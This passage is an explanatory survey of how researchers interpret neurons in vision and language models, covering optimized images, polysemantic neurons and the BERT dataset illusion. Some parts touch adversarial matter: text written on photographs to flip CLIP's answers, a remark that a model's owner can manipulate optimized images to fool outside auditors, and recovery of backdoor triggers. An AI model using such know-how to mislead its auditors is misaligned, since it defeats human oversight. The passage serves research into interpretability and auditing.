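where g(x) is the list of activations in the earlier layer, f turns that list into the neuron's activation, and w holds the probe's weights. The symbol ∇f stands for the slopes of f, which give the change in the neuron's activation for a small change in each earlier activation. The symbol ⊙ means that the two lists are multiplied entry by entry. Activation times slope is an attribution, so the second term rewards evidence of the theme only to the extent that it helps to activate the neuron.

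A simpler objective would add wᵀg(x) and leave out the slopes. Suppose the theme is text and two earlier units each have a probe weight of 1. The first has an activation of 5 and a slope of 0, meaning that small changes in it don't affect the neuron. The second has an activation of 2 and a slope of 0.5. The simpler objective adds 5 + 2 = 7 points, 5 of them for lettering that doesn't affect the neuron. The faceted objective adds 5 · 0 + 2 · 0.5 = 1 point, all from the second unit. Goh and colleagues found that the faceted objective gave far better images, and they think the reason is that it filters out activations that don't affect the neuron.

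The researcher has to think of the theme first, so the method can't reveal a facet that nobody expected. If the theme is faces, the method will push the image toward a face even if the neuron has no face facet. The face is good evidence of such a facet only if the image activates the neuron strongly.

### Changing the answer with a written word

If a picture of a piggy bank and a row of dollar signs activate the same neuron, adding dollar signs to a picture of something else should make the model more likely to answer "piggy bank". Goh and colleagues tested this by writing a short text eight times at fixed positions on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They counted a success when the target class became the model's top answer, excluding photographs the model had already put in that class. Without the text, the model classified 74.2% of the photographs correctly.

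| Target class | Text on the photograph | Pixels changed | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waste container | "trash" | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| Great white shark | "shark" | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| Siamese cat | "meow" | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| Piggy bank | three dollar signs | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The text itself caused the change, since merely covering 8% of a picture would rarely make one particular class out of 1,000 the top answer.

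It is less certain that the change went through the neurons in question, since a written word alters many activations at once. The best evidence is that the team found "trash", "meow" and the dollar signs by looking for neurons that seemed sensitive to text, and the attacks then worked. One such neuron responds to waste containers and also to the words "trash", "waste" and "garbage". "Shark" came from a brute-force search through class names, so its success is not evidence about any particular neuron. In its announcement of the work, OpenAI attributes the piggy-bank result to a "finance neuron", number 1330. A more direct test would be to hold that neuron at its original value while adding the dollar signs. If the attack still worked as often, the neuron would not be the explanation.

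The team did intervene on neurons that help CLIP match images to emotion words. For each emotion they showed, they ran the image network on a blank picture and raised the activation of the neuron that attribution ranked highest, and the score of the matching emotion word went up. This steering supports the part of the account about how the neurons affect the output, without relying on any particular kind of picture.

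Photographs and words that activate the same neuron share a downstream role partly because the neuron passes on one number at each position. An activation of 10 from a photograph is the same signal to the next layer as an activation of 10 from a word. The rest of the network could still have used other evidence, such as the plainly visible dog, to overrule the word, but in the attacks it often did not.

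Facets that do the same job do not necessarily form one concept, because unrelated things can also share a downstream role. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, traced each neuron's effect through the later attention heads to the output. They could approximate that effect by a single direction in the space where CLIP compares images with text. When they broke these directions down into descriptions, many neurons corresponded to several unrelated concepts, such as ships and cars. They used these accidental links to generate images that CLIP misclassified, much as Goh and colleagues had done with words. If a shared downstream role were enough, the neuron for ships and cars would be as multifaceted as the one for Spider-Man.

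Goh and colleagues also found neurons that fall in between. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another to actors and velociraptors. They call these neurons "conjoined" because the concepts overlap superficially in one facet but then generalize in different directions. The overlap here is probably spelling. The concepts might have been hard for the model to tell apart early in training, though the team did not rule out coincidence.

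### Several descriptions for one unit

A unit that responds to several things can be given several labels. Older methods did this by combining known concepts. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) mentions labels such as "cat OR dog" and weighted sums such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat. Newer methods, such as *VITAL* (2025), try to find the groups of preferred pictures themselves. *VITAL* draws the concepts of a polysemantic neuron as separate images.

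In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) split neurons according to what activates them in the previous layer. For each strong activation, they list the contributions from that layer, calculated as they were for the clocks that activated the curve detector. They scale these lists as vectors to equal length, so that only the relative sizes of the contributions matter, and cluster them with an algorithm that sets the number of clusters automatically. Each cluster becomes a subunit with its own share of the neuron's weights. The shares add up to the original weights, so the subunits' weighted sums add up exactly to the neuron's.

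Any division of the weights that adds up to the original weights would be exact, so exactness is no evidence that the subunits mean anything. The team therefore compared their subunits with random divisions, which scored substantially worse on every measure of coherence they used. They also chose one concept per unit and used it to predict activations on new images. In DINOv2, an image network, the average correlation between predicted and real activations was about 0.10 for the original neurons and 0.34 for the subunits. The subunit predictions were much better but still left most of the variation unexplained.

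With one group of settings, the method split 673 of the 768 neurons in a DINOv2 layer, or 88%. That is far more than Goh and colleagues found by inspection. They judged 76% of 50 CLIP neurons interpretable, 18% polysemantic with interpretable facets, and 6% uninterpretable. The two studies used different models, but they also applied different criteria. A person who sees that a neuron responds to photographs, drawings and the name of Spider-Man will probably call it interpretable. A clustering algorithm doesn't take the shared subject into account, and will split the neuron if the photographs and the words activate it through different paths in the network. By that standard, the grocery-store neuron would very likely be split too.

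*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports the average number of descriptions per neuron in language models, rather than the share of neurons with more than one meaning. A language model drafts explanations from texts that strongly activate a neuron, a second step splits them into single conditions, and a clustering step merges similar ones. Neurons in Llama 3.1 8B averaged between 4.5 and 5.5 descriptions, depending on the layer, while those in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B averaged between 2.2 and 2.5. These averages are probably too high for neurons in general, because the study used the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer. Some descriptions also overlap. One neuron has separate descriptions for the town name "Rolla", for towns known for particular institutions, and for towns anywhere in the world, which most people would count as one concept.

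*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) sorts 1,000 texts from the top 1% of a unit's activations into clusters by meaning. It always uses five clusters, which avoids the problem of choosing a number. A language model then labels each cluster, and the more similar the five labels are, the less polysemantic the unit. This method scores every unit but does not count how many units needed more than one label.

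The evidence that PRISM's five labels work better than one is also weaker than it looks, because part of the advantage comes from having five attempts. On neurons in GPT-2 XL, the best of the five labels scored 0.85 at separating matching texts from control texts, where 0.5 is chance. An older method with a single label scored 0.64. But when the researchers gave neurons labels that belonged to other neurons, the best of the five wrong labels still scored 0.65. The average over the five correct labels was also 0.65, about the same as for the single label.

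PRISM's similarity score still depends on human judgment about what belongs together. It comes from a language model that learned from human writing which phrases are similar, and somebody has to choose a cutoff. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) calibrates its index against a null, a baseline for what would appear by chance. This helps reject accidental clusters, but it doesn't help with the grocery store example, where the clusters are real and the only question is whether to count them as one thing.

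The number of subunits found in a neuron also depends partly on the settings. Bağcı and colleagues ran their main comparison at about eight subunits per neuron and their tests of the clustering settings at about four, on the same layer of the same network. A claim that a neuron has four or eight meanings is therefore incomplete without the method and settings that produced it.

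## Class units whose optimized images are processed unlike photographs

The main argument for optimized images is that, unlike top photographs, they should leave out things that merely appear alongside what activates a unit. The curve detector's optimized images did leave those things out.

The argument depends on the assumptions that people can interpret an optimized image correctly and that the network processes it much as it processes photographs. Researchers have tested both, and the results are less encouraging than the curve detector example suggests.

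### Predicting activations from reference images

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) asked people to predict how channels of InceptionV1 respond to new photographs. Participants saw nine reference images that activated a channel strongly and nine that activated it very weakly. They then chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly, so guessing would be right half the time. The researchers took one photograph from the top of the channel's activation range and the other from the bottom because they wanted to measure the best performance people could achieve.

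The first experiment had 10 participants. They chose correctly 82% of the time when the references were optimized images and 92% of the time when they were photographs. Without references, they did little better than guessing. With photographs, they were also more confident and answered correctly about 3.7 seconds faster. A second experiment, with 23 participants, found a larger gap, with 72% correct for optimized images and 91% for photographs. When participants saw only one strongly activating image, the way many papers present optimized images, the figures were 64% and 73%. Neither experience with neural networks nor the use of channels hand-picked for their clear optimized images made a significant difference.

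Optimized images are informative, but less so than the photographs included as a simple baseline. The photographs may have had an unfair advantage because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues answer that such explanations are mainly meant to show how units behave on natural inputs. That is fair for prediction, but their test doesn't address the main argument for optimization, because it can't separate what a unit responds to from what often appears alongside it. If a channel responds to dogs and most dogs in the dataset stand on grass, a participant who matches the grass will usually choose correctly without recognizing that the channel responds to dogs.

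### Covering part of a photograph

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a test in which matching the grass would often fail. They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and covered a square of 90 by 90 pixels, about a sixth of the image, with the average color of the covered area. A program compared all possible positions for the square and kept the two versions with the highest and lowest remaining activation. Participants saw nine reference images for the channel and chose the version they thought activated it more. Someone who knows that the channel responds to dogs should choose the version in which the dog is still visible.

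The study used 323 crowd workers, each of whom saw only one kind of reference. Two of the researchers also did the task as experts, using every kind of reference.

| Reference images | Crowd workers correct | Experts correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimized images | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Five photographs and four optimized images | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs, blurred except for the most important patch | 66% | 70% |
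| None | 60% | 62% |

All the references helped crowd workers slightly and about equally. Two rules that use no references did nearly as well. Always keeping the main object visible and always covering the area with less contrast were each right 63% of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore found no sign that optimized images help people understand causes better than photographs do.

This finding is too weak to show that optimized images don't isolate causes. Even the best reference images raised crowd workers' accuracy by only seven percentage points, which left little room for differences between kinds of reference image. The square had a fixed size and shape, so it could not always cover exactly the part that mattered. Workers did better when the two versions differed more in activation, and on a few channels that responded to something obvious, such as one that seemed to respond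 to yellow and black.

The photographs no longer had the large lead they had in the earlier study. Part of that lead may have come from a general resemblance to the references, which doesn't help in this task because both choices are versions of the same photograph.

### Comparing the activations layer by layer

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested whether InceptionV1 processes optimized images as it processes photographs, without using human participants. They used the class units in its final layer because it is clear which photographs the optimized image for a class should resemble.

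For every layer, the team compared the activations that two images produced, using the Spearman correlation. This ranks the activations for each image and measures how well the two rankings agree. They computed its average for three kinds of pair:

- r_same, for two photographs of the same class
- r_diff, for two photographs of different classes
- r_opt, for an optimized image and a photograph of its class

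Raw correlations are hard to interpret because even unrelated photographs have something in common. The team therefore rescaled them:

score = (r_opt − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff)

A score of 1 means that the optimized image resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble one another. A score of 0 means that it resembles them only as much as photographs of other classes do. For example, if photographs of the class had a correlation of 0.50 with one another in some layer and 0.30 with photographs of other classes, and the optimized image had a correlation of 0.32 with photographs of its class, the score would be (0.32 − 0.30) / (0.50 − 0.30) = 0.1.

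The score was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. In many of the earlier layers, photographs of cats were no more similar to the optimized cat image than to photographs of flowers or pizza. Two other measures of similarity showed the same pattern. The full comparison would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so the team used 10 randomly chosen classes with 10 optimized images each.

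The low scores in the earliest layers are not very surprising. These layers respond to things like edges and colors, and an optimized image can have strange colors and still show a recognizable cat. The rescaling can also exaggerate small differences. If r_same is 0.32 and r_diff is 0.30, a change of only 0.02 in r_opt moves the score from 0 to 1. The team dropped the few layers where the gap was below 0.01. The middle layers are a bigger problem for the method because they contain detectors for parts of objects, and a good picture of a cat should activate many of the same part detectors as a photograph.

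Geirhos and colleagues tested whether any unusual image would score badly, using same-class photographs from two other collections. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet but is somewhat harder for standard networks, and NINCO contains only objects from outside those classes. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class in these collections resembled each other much more than the optimized images resembled ImageNet photographs. Either the optimized images score low for some reason other than being unusual, or they are far more unusual than NINCO's photographs.

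A high score would not prove that an optimized image accurately shows what a unit responds to. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass in a dataset where every cow stands on grass. An optimized image of a realistic cow on grass would pass the check, even though the unit does not respond to the cow.

The same example shows that the check can also be too strict. Suppose the unit responds only to cows. An ideal optimized image would leave out the grass, so it would not activate the grass detectors that photographs of cows activate. This would lower the image's score, even though optimization is supposed to leave out the grass. The effect probably accounts for some of the gap, but it doesn't explain scores near 0 in layers that should respond to the cow's head and legs.

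An optimized image with a low score may still show the right object, but it is poor evidence of how the network gets from a photograph to the unit's activation. This conclusion is well supported for InceptionV1's class units and the standard optimization method, but extending it to hidden units is more speculative. The curve detectors, for example, are much closer to the pixels, and the evidence from weights and drawn curves independently supports their optimized images.

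### What a maximum leaves open

Geirhos and colleagues proved that no method based only on a unit's extreme activations can guarantee good predictions of its other activations, even with a better optimizer.

Let f(x) be a unit's activation on input x, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a perfect optimizer returns the input x_max that activates the unit most, the input x_min that activates it least, and the two activations f_max and f_min. A researcher then uses some rule to turn these four results into a prediction D(x) for every input. The theorem states that for any rule and any f, there is a function f′ with the same four results such that, for at least one input x,

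|f′(x) − D(x)| ≥ (f_max − f_min) / 2

Always guessing the midpoint between f_min and f_max never gives a larger error than this. So in the worst case, seeing the two images doesn't help someone who already knows these two values.

Two simple functions show why. Let x be the amount of fur in a picture, from 0 to 1, and consider two units:

f₁(x) = max(0.2x, 1.8x − 0.8)

f₂(x) = min(1.8x, 0.2x + 0.8)

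Both units have an activation of 0 with no fur and 1 with as much fur as possible, so their optimized images are identical. At x = 0.5, the first has an activation of 0.1 and the second 0.9. A prediction of 0.5 is wrong by 0.4 for both, and any other prediction is wrong by more for one of them. Moving the two middle values closer to 0 and 1 moves the unavoidable error closer to 0.5, the theorem's limit. "Fur" is a reasonable label for either unit, but the first barely responds to most furry pictures, while the second responds strongly to many of them.

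The theorem holds even for functions that never decrease, like the two above, and for functions that a neural network can compute. A related result shows that knowing the extremes does not guarantee a correct answer even to the easier question of whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Among the kinds of function the team considered, only constants and straight-line functions of a single input always allowed exact prediction. The argument is no reason to prefer photographs to optimized images, because it also applies to top-activating examples. Two functions can have the same ten highest peaks and differ elsewhere.

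Trained networks are far from arbitrary functions, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that theirs is a worst-case result. However, they note that the functions in their proof are simple ones that training could easily produce. They leave open how often it does. They also point out that a person who predicts one unit well from its extremes would predict some other possible unit badly, and cannot know in advance which of the two is in the network.

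That is right about guarantees, but it matters a lot whether the other unit ever occurs. The 82% accuracy in the first human study suggests that real units usually behave as people expect from their optimized images, at least on photographs that activate them very strongly or very weakly. This is compatible with the theorem, which concerns only what could happen. We learn little from either result about ordinary photographs that activate a unit moderately.

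Geirhos and colleagues also examined whether simpler units are easier to interpret. For 84 units, they measured how sharply the optimization path turned in its first steps. Units with smaller turns tended to be easier for people to interpret (a correlation of −0.36 between turning and interpretability). A second measure, how far the whole path strayed from a straight line, showed no relation to interpretability, so the evidence is only preliminary.

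They advise using optimized images to form hypotheses, not to confirm them. An image full of fur is a good reason to test whether a channel responds to fur, but the test should use other evidence, such as photographs, drawings or the weights. Anyone who controls a model can also manipulate its optimized images while leaving its behavior on photographs almost unchanged, so an outside auditor should not rely on optimized images.

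### Matching natural images

If maximizing activation leads the optimizer away from natural images, a possible remedy is to stop maximizing it. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) gives another reason to consider this, using optimized images for a model that predicts brain responses. For a brain region known to respond to faces, the image with the highest activation was not the clearest face. The paper recommends running the optimizer several times and choosing a representative image by eye. Choosing by eye makes sense when the region's preference is already known, but for an unknown unit it would favor whatever the researcher expects to see.

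*VITAL*, by Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, optimizes an image to resemble real images rather than to maximize activation. Its reference images are about 50 photographs of the class for a class unit, or patches of photographs that strongly activate the unit for a hidden unit. For each channel, the method sorts the activations across all positions in each reference image by size, then averages the sorted lists. It then adjusts the new image until its own sorted lists match these averages.

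Suppose an eye-detecting channel covers four positions, and its average sorted activations on photographs are 0, 0, 1 and 8. An image with eyes everywhere might produce 8, 9, 9 and 9. The mean squared difference is (64 + 81 + 64 + 1) / 4 = 52.5, so the program removes most of the eyes. An image with activations of 0, 8, 0 and 1 has no penalty, because only the sorted values matter. The penalty discourages the repeated patterns common in older optimized images.

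*VITAL*'s images are much easier to recognize. The image network ResNet50 assigned only 21.3% of the images from standard optimization to the intended class, even though the method had been maximizing that class's score, compared with 99.9% of *VITAL*'s. CLIP, which played no part in making the images, correctly classified 6.7% of the standard images and 66.6% of *VITAL*'s, close to its 69.1% for real photographs. In a study with 58 people, *VITAL*'s images also did best when participants described them without hints.

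A recognizable image may not accurately describe the unit, though. *VITAL* begins with photographs of the class, so we would expect the result to look like the class. Some of what it shows may come from the photographs and not from anything the unit responds to, which is the problem optimization was meant to solve. When the researchers corrupted some of the reference images, ResNet50 still classified 99.9% of the results correctly at the highest corruption level tested, but CLIP's accuracy fell from 66.6% to 47.3%. The choice of references clearly affects what appears in the image, and this effect doesn't show up in the network's own classification.

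To reduce this problem, *VITAL* can multiply each activation by its attribution to the unit before matching. If grass often appears behind birds but contributes nothing to a beak detector, its activations then have little effect. For a class unit representing a kind of mushroom, the image showed a whole mushroom without attribution, but concentrated on the cap and the color of the spores when attribution was used. *VITAL*'s supplement describes this as a trade-off between how easily people understand an image and how faithful it is to what the network uses. For an audit, the image made with attribution is probably more useful, even if fewer people would recognize it.

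There is less evidence on hidden units. Across 90 hidden units, the researchers compared activations on generated images with activations on each unit's top 50 photographs, using a score for which 0.5 means that neither set tends to produce higher activations. *VITAL* scored 0.56 and standard optimization 0.31, so the standard images usually activated the units less than the top photographs did. This is odd because standard optimization maximizes activation, and Geirhos and colleagues found that optimized images usually produce much larger activations than photographs, including in ResNet50. The settings used for standard optimization may explain the difference, which is a reason to check how strongly an optimized image activates its unit before interpreting it.

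*VITAL* matches activations inside the network, so it should do well on the layer-by-layer check almost by design, and a good score would be weaker evidence for it than for other methods. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) raises the broader concern that any hand-designed constraint, including *VITAL*'s, may introduce biases from outside the network. The paper proposes a different way to keep images natural, but some outside assumption about what counts as natural seems hard to avoid.

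### Generated texts for language models

Optimization is harder with text because there is nothing halfway between two words. A program can change a pixel slightly, but it has to replace a whole token. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, trained a language model to write strongly activating texts instead. They call it a MAEM, for "maximally-activating example metamodel". It is a modified copy of the model under study, Qwen3.6-27B. It takes a direction v as input and writes a text x, which the original model then scores:

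s(v, x) = max over tokens t of cos(v, h_t(x))

Here h_t(x) is the original model's list of activations at token t in one layer. The MAEM was first trained on pairs of directions and existing texts, then trained further to make high-scoring texts more likely. Anyone can check whether a text works by running the original model on it.

The team tested the MAEM on 512 SAE features it had not seen in training. The generated texts were fluent, and at least one of eight activated the feature in 89% of cases. In 31% of cases, the best text activated the feature more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 million tokens. For 6.5% of the features, none of 64 texts activated them. These failures were concentrated among rare features and those that depend on position, such as features for lists and tables.

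Generated texts are most useful when a corpus has few good examples. The team built directions for 334 known concepts and asked a language model to identify each concept from a list of ten. The model was right 95.8% of the time when given eight MAEM texts, compared with 61.4% when given the best passages from the corpus. The team also trained small add-ons that made a model produce certain words after a secret trigger. When the triggers were ordinary words, such as "violin", 69% of the texts generated from the add-on's input direction named the trigger. That figure counts only the sign of the direction that worked better, and an investigator who didn't know the trigger couldn't tell which sign that was. With texts from both signs included, the figure was 35%. When the trigger was a three-digit number, no text named it.

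Corpus passages were better than generated texts for describing SAE features. A language model wrote descriptions from each kind of example, and a second step tested whether the descriptions could be used to identify new passages that activated the feature. Descriptions based on corpus passages matched 71% of these new passages, compared with 38% for descriptions based on generated texts. The descriptions based on generated texts also matched fewer passages that did not activate the feature, so they were accurate but too narrow. De Schamphelaere and colleagues attribute this mainly to a lack of variety in the generated texts, since training rewards the single best text. But choosing more varied texts from those the MAEM had written did not close the gap.

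As in the first human study, the test favored dataset examples because the new passages also came from a corpus. The 71% measures how well a description based on corpus passages works on similar text. The description might do much worse on a different kind of text.

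## A BERT neuron whose apparent meaning changes with the dataset

One method is enough to produce conflicting descriptions of a unit, if researchers apply it to several datasets. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, describe how this happened with BERT, a language model from Google that turns a text into a representation instead of continuing it. They looked at the sentences that activated neuron 221 in its final layer most strongly:

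| Dataset | Sentences | Top sentences for neuron 221 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions from the website Quora | 164,246 | Questions about the meaning of a song |
| Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset | 58,645 | Statements about events that begin with a date |
| Online novels | 198,085 | Someone taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase |

Someone who saw only the first row would probably label this a neuron for song titles. That label doesn't fit the other two rows, even though the model and method were the same for all three.

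### Patterns in ten sentences

To find out how common this is, the team added a random sample of 203,736 Wikipedia sentences, bringing the total to 624,712. BERT puts a special marker in front of every sentence, and the team used the final layer's 768 numbers at that marker to represent the sentence. Each of these numbers is called a "neuron" here, but in the stricter usage of Elhage and colleagues it would be a direction, because it has no nonlinearity of its own.

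Pairs of annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. A pattern could be a topic, a phrase or a similar length, but at least three of the ten sentences had to share it. The annotators knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not how the team had chosen them.

| How the team chose the ten sentences | Number | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | Only one did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
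| Highest activation of a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Highest value along a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The last row shows that the annotators did not imagine most of the patterns. But the random directions, which are a matched control, usually had a clear pattern too, just as often as the neurons did. A clear pattern in a neuron's top ten sentences is therefore no evidence that the neuron has a special role.

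On average, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets. Comparing this with the same count for four samples from a single dataset would show how much of the variety comes from changing datasets.

### Why the top sentences differ

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three sources for the illusion: differences between datasets, local clusters of similar sentences, and errors by annotators.

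BERT represents each sentence as a point in a 768-dimensional space, and each dataset fills only part of that space. The four datasets formed separate clusters on a two-dimensional map, and a linear classifier could distinguish them with high accuracy. So the sentences farthest along a direction in one dataset may not resemble those farthest along it in another.

This explains why the patterns change. To explain why there are patterns at all, the team points to the way BERT places similar sentences close together. If one sentence is at the edge of a dataset, its neighbors probably are too, so the top ten sentences tend to share a topic whether or not the direction has anything to do with it.

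A made-up example in two dimensions shows both effects. Each sentence has a position (x, y), and the unit's activation is x. The last column gives each sentence's value along another direction, −0.6x + 0.8y, which stands in for a random one.

| Sentences | Dataset | Positions | Activation of the unit | Value along the other direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two about songs | Questions | (4.0, 3.0), (3.8, 3.2) | 4.0, 3.8 | 0.0, 0.3 |
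| Two about jobs | Questions | (1.0, 4.0), (1.2, 4.2) | 1.0, 1.2 | 2.6, 2.6 |
| Two about dated events | Encyclopedia | (3.0, −2.0), (2.8, −2.2) | 3.0, 2.8 | −3.4, −3.4 |
| Two about villages | Encyclopedia | (1.0, −1.0), (0.8, −1.2) | 1.0, 0.8 | −1.4, −1.4 |

The unit's top two sentences are about songs in one dataset and dated events in the other. The song sentences are only about 0.3 apart, while the nearest dated event is more than 5 away, so the two topics share only a high value of x. In the other direction, the topics are equally clear, with jobs at the top of one dataset and villages at the top of the other.

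To test the explanation in BERT, the team measured how similar the top sentences were to each other, and how similar each was to its ten nearest neighbors in the full space. If the top sentences come from a local cluster, these two sets of similarities should overlap. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap averaged 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for directions without one. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.0004), so local clusters probably contribute. But both averages are close to zero, so they only weakly support the paper's stronger conclusion that the patterns arise mainly from local clusters.

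A few unusual sentences also appear in the top tens of many neurons. In the Quora dataset, the 1% of sentences farthest from the others filled 48% of the top-ten places. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. The song questions that activated neuron 221 have the same odd nested quotation marks, so they may rank highly partly because they are far from other sentences. But outliers can't be the whole explanation, because the illusion persisted when the team removed the farthest 1% or 10% of sentences.

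Annotators differed a lot in how readily they saw patterns, with one recording 1.6 per direction and another only 0.56. This adds noise to the count of 2.5 patterns per neuron, but it can't explain the gap between 80% for neurons and 14% for random sentences, since the annotators did not know which they were seeing.

### Sampling artifacts or real facets

The measurements correctly show that, among Quora questions, neuron 221 activates most strongly on questions about songs. But it is a mistake to treat "song titles" as a general description of the neuron, because that would also be a prediction about other text. Wikipedia has plenty of sentences about songs, and if the neuron responded to songs everywhere, some of those sentences should have been among the ones that activated it most there too.

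*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, a 2023 paper on a different interpretability illusion, attributes the BERT result to "subtle polysemanticity". On this reading, song questions and dated events are both real facets of the neuron, and each dataset reveals one. This is possible, but the random directions make it hard to accept on this evidence, because the same reasoning would give almost every direction in the space several facets. That may be true in a weak sense, since a random direction will overlap slightly with many concepts if BERT stores them in superposition. The case for a song facet would be stronger if new and reworded questions about songs reliably activated neuron 221, and activated it more than they activated random directions.

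There is better evidence that some directions keep their meaning across datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted each dataset's sentences by a neuron's activation, divided them into five equal groups, and counted how often a given word occurred in each group. They then checked whether the count rose or fell steadily from the lowest group to the highest. Five counts in random order would rise or fall steadily 1.7% of the time, but in single datasets 23% to 30% of the neuron-word pairs did.

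The trend was steady in all four datasets for 1.9% of the combinations, or about 17 of the 915 tested words per neuron. The count rose in all four datasets for 0.8% of combinations and fell in all four for another 0.8%, so most of the steady trends agreed in direction. If each dataset's trend had gone up or down independently, only one in eight would have agreed.

The words that most often had consistent trends were common ones such as "can", "is", "are" and "was". So the pattern that holds across datasets looks more like grammar or style than a topic such as songs. Someone reading the top ten sentences would probably miss this pattern, because their shared topic is much easier to notice than a slightly higher rate of "was".

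### More datasets and more levels of activation

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets. The results need to stay separate. In the two-dimensional example, merging the datasets would put both song sentences at the top and hide the dated events. The same would often happen in BERT. When the team compared the top ten activations from pairs of datasets, the two ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, a merged top ten would come entirely from one dataset.

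*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) uses the Pile, a collection of many smaller datasets. The top examples for each neuron studied came from at least two of those datasets. This gives some protection against the illusion, but according to the paper, it could still occur if a neuron's highest activations appeared only in one kind of text.

The same problem can appear when the language changes. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) selected SAE features in the language model Gemma 3 27B that were active both on an English sentence and on a reworded Russian translation of it. The features' labels described content, such as "political leaders". In a late layer, the features were inactive on 7.3% of reworded English sentences but on 30.1% of Serbian translations. Serbian has two alphabets that convert exactly into each other, and the features missed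 25.6% of sentences in the Latin alphabet and 34.6% of the same sentences in Cyrillic. The comparison with English is somewhat unfair because Karne had used the English originals to select the features, but this can't explain the difference between the alphabets. The labels named a reasonable concept but didn't show where the feature fails to detect it. Karne suggests drawing top-activating examples from several languages, but did not test whether this helps.

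Part of what looks like dependence on the dataset can be noise. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, had a language model describe the same SAE features using the Pile, general web text, Wikipedia and computer code. A second step scored how well each description predicted the feature's activations. To measure whether a feature kept its score, they used the intraclass correlation:

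ICC = (variance between features) / (variance between features + variance within features)

If features differ from one another with a variance of 0.01, but each feature's own score varies across datasets with a variance of 0.03, the ICC is 0.25. Values below 0.5 count as poor. For detection, in which a model uses the description to pick out the texts that activate the feature, the ICC across datasets was 0.15 in one language model and 0.41 in another. But when van der Ben and colleagues kept the dataset fixed and drew a different ten examples from the top 100, the ICC in the same two models was 0.18 and 0.07. A feature whose score changes between two datasets may therefore not have changed its behavior. In one case, five draws led to nearly identical descriptions, yet their scores on a test of predicted activation ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Average scores barely show this variation because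 they stay similar while the scores of individual features rise and fall.

Even with several datasets, researchers miss most of a unit's activity if they look only at the examples that activate it most in each one. The curve detector's weaker activations, for example, supplied most of its total output. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) compared descriptions based on the top examples with descriptions based on examples from across the range of activation. They tested both on 100 texts that activated the feature, ten from each tenth of its range, and 100 that did not.

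Descriptions based on top examples were better at excluding texts that did not activate the feature, but they missed more of the texts that activated it weakly than descriptions based on the whole range of activations, which were sometimes too broad to be useful. Most tests would not reveal this trade-off because they also use mainly top examples. The choice of dataset can also affect whether a feature activates at all, and so whether there is anything to describe. In one SAE, 15% of the features were never active on one dataset, compared with 1% on another.

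Sampling the whole range would not by itself have corrected the label for neuron 221, because the Quora texts are questions at every activation level. The two remedies address different gaps, and researchers can combine sampling across levels with other safeguards. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the activation range, and tests the descriptions on separate articles. Two language models write descriptions, and each tests the other's. Some test texts activate a similar feature but not the one being described, which makes it harder for a vague description to score well.

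### Three explainers and three scores

Even when the examples are fixed, the description can depend on which model writes it. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, built a tool that shows researchers where such models disagree. They applied it to all 16,384 features of an SAE for the language model Gemma 2 9B, using 20 activating examples per feature, five from each quarter of the activation range. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote the descriptions.

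The tool splits each explanation into phrases and groups phrases with similar meanings. An explainer's phrases share a total weight of 1. The tool multiplies the total weight of each group by (n − 1)/2, where n is the number of explainers in the group, then adds the results and divides by 3. Suppose one explainer writes "dates", another writes "dates" and "battles", and a third writes "royal titles". The "dates" group has a weight of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 and two explainers, so it contributes 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The other groups have only one explainer each, so they contribute nothing, and the agreement score is 0.75 / 3 = 0.25. If all three had written only "dates", the score would be 1.

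Each explanation also gets three scores. The detection score tests whether a model can use the explanation to recognize texts that activate the feature, and the fuzzing score tests whether it can recognize the right words within them. The embedding score measures whether the explanation is closer in meaning to activating texts than to others. The scores can differ for good reasons. If a feature is active on "of" only in the names of universities, the explanation "the word 'of'" identifies the right word but not the right texts, so it should do better on fuzzing than on detection. The scores are also not equally trustworthy. Paulo and colleagues found that their correlation with human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.59 for detection and 0.32 for embedding.

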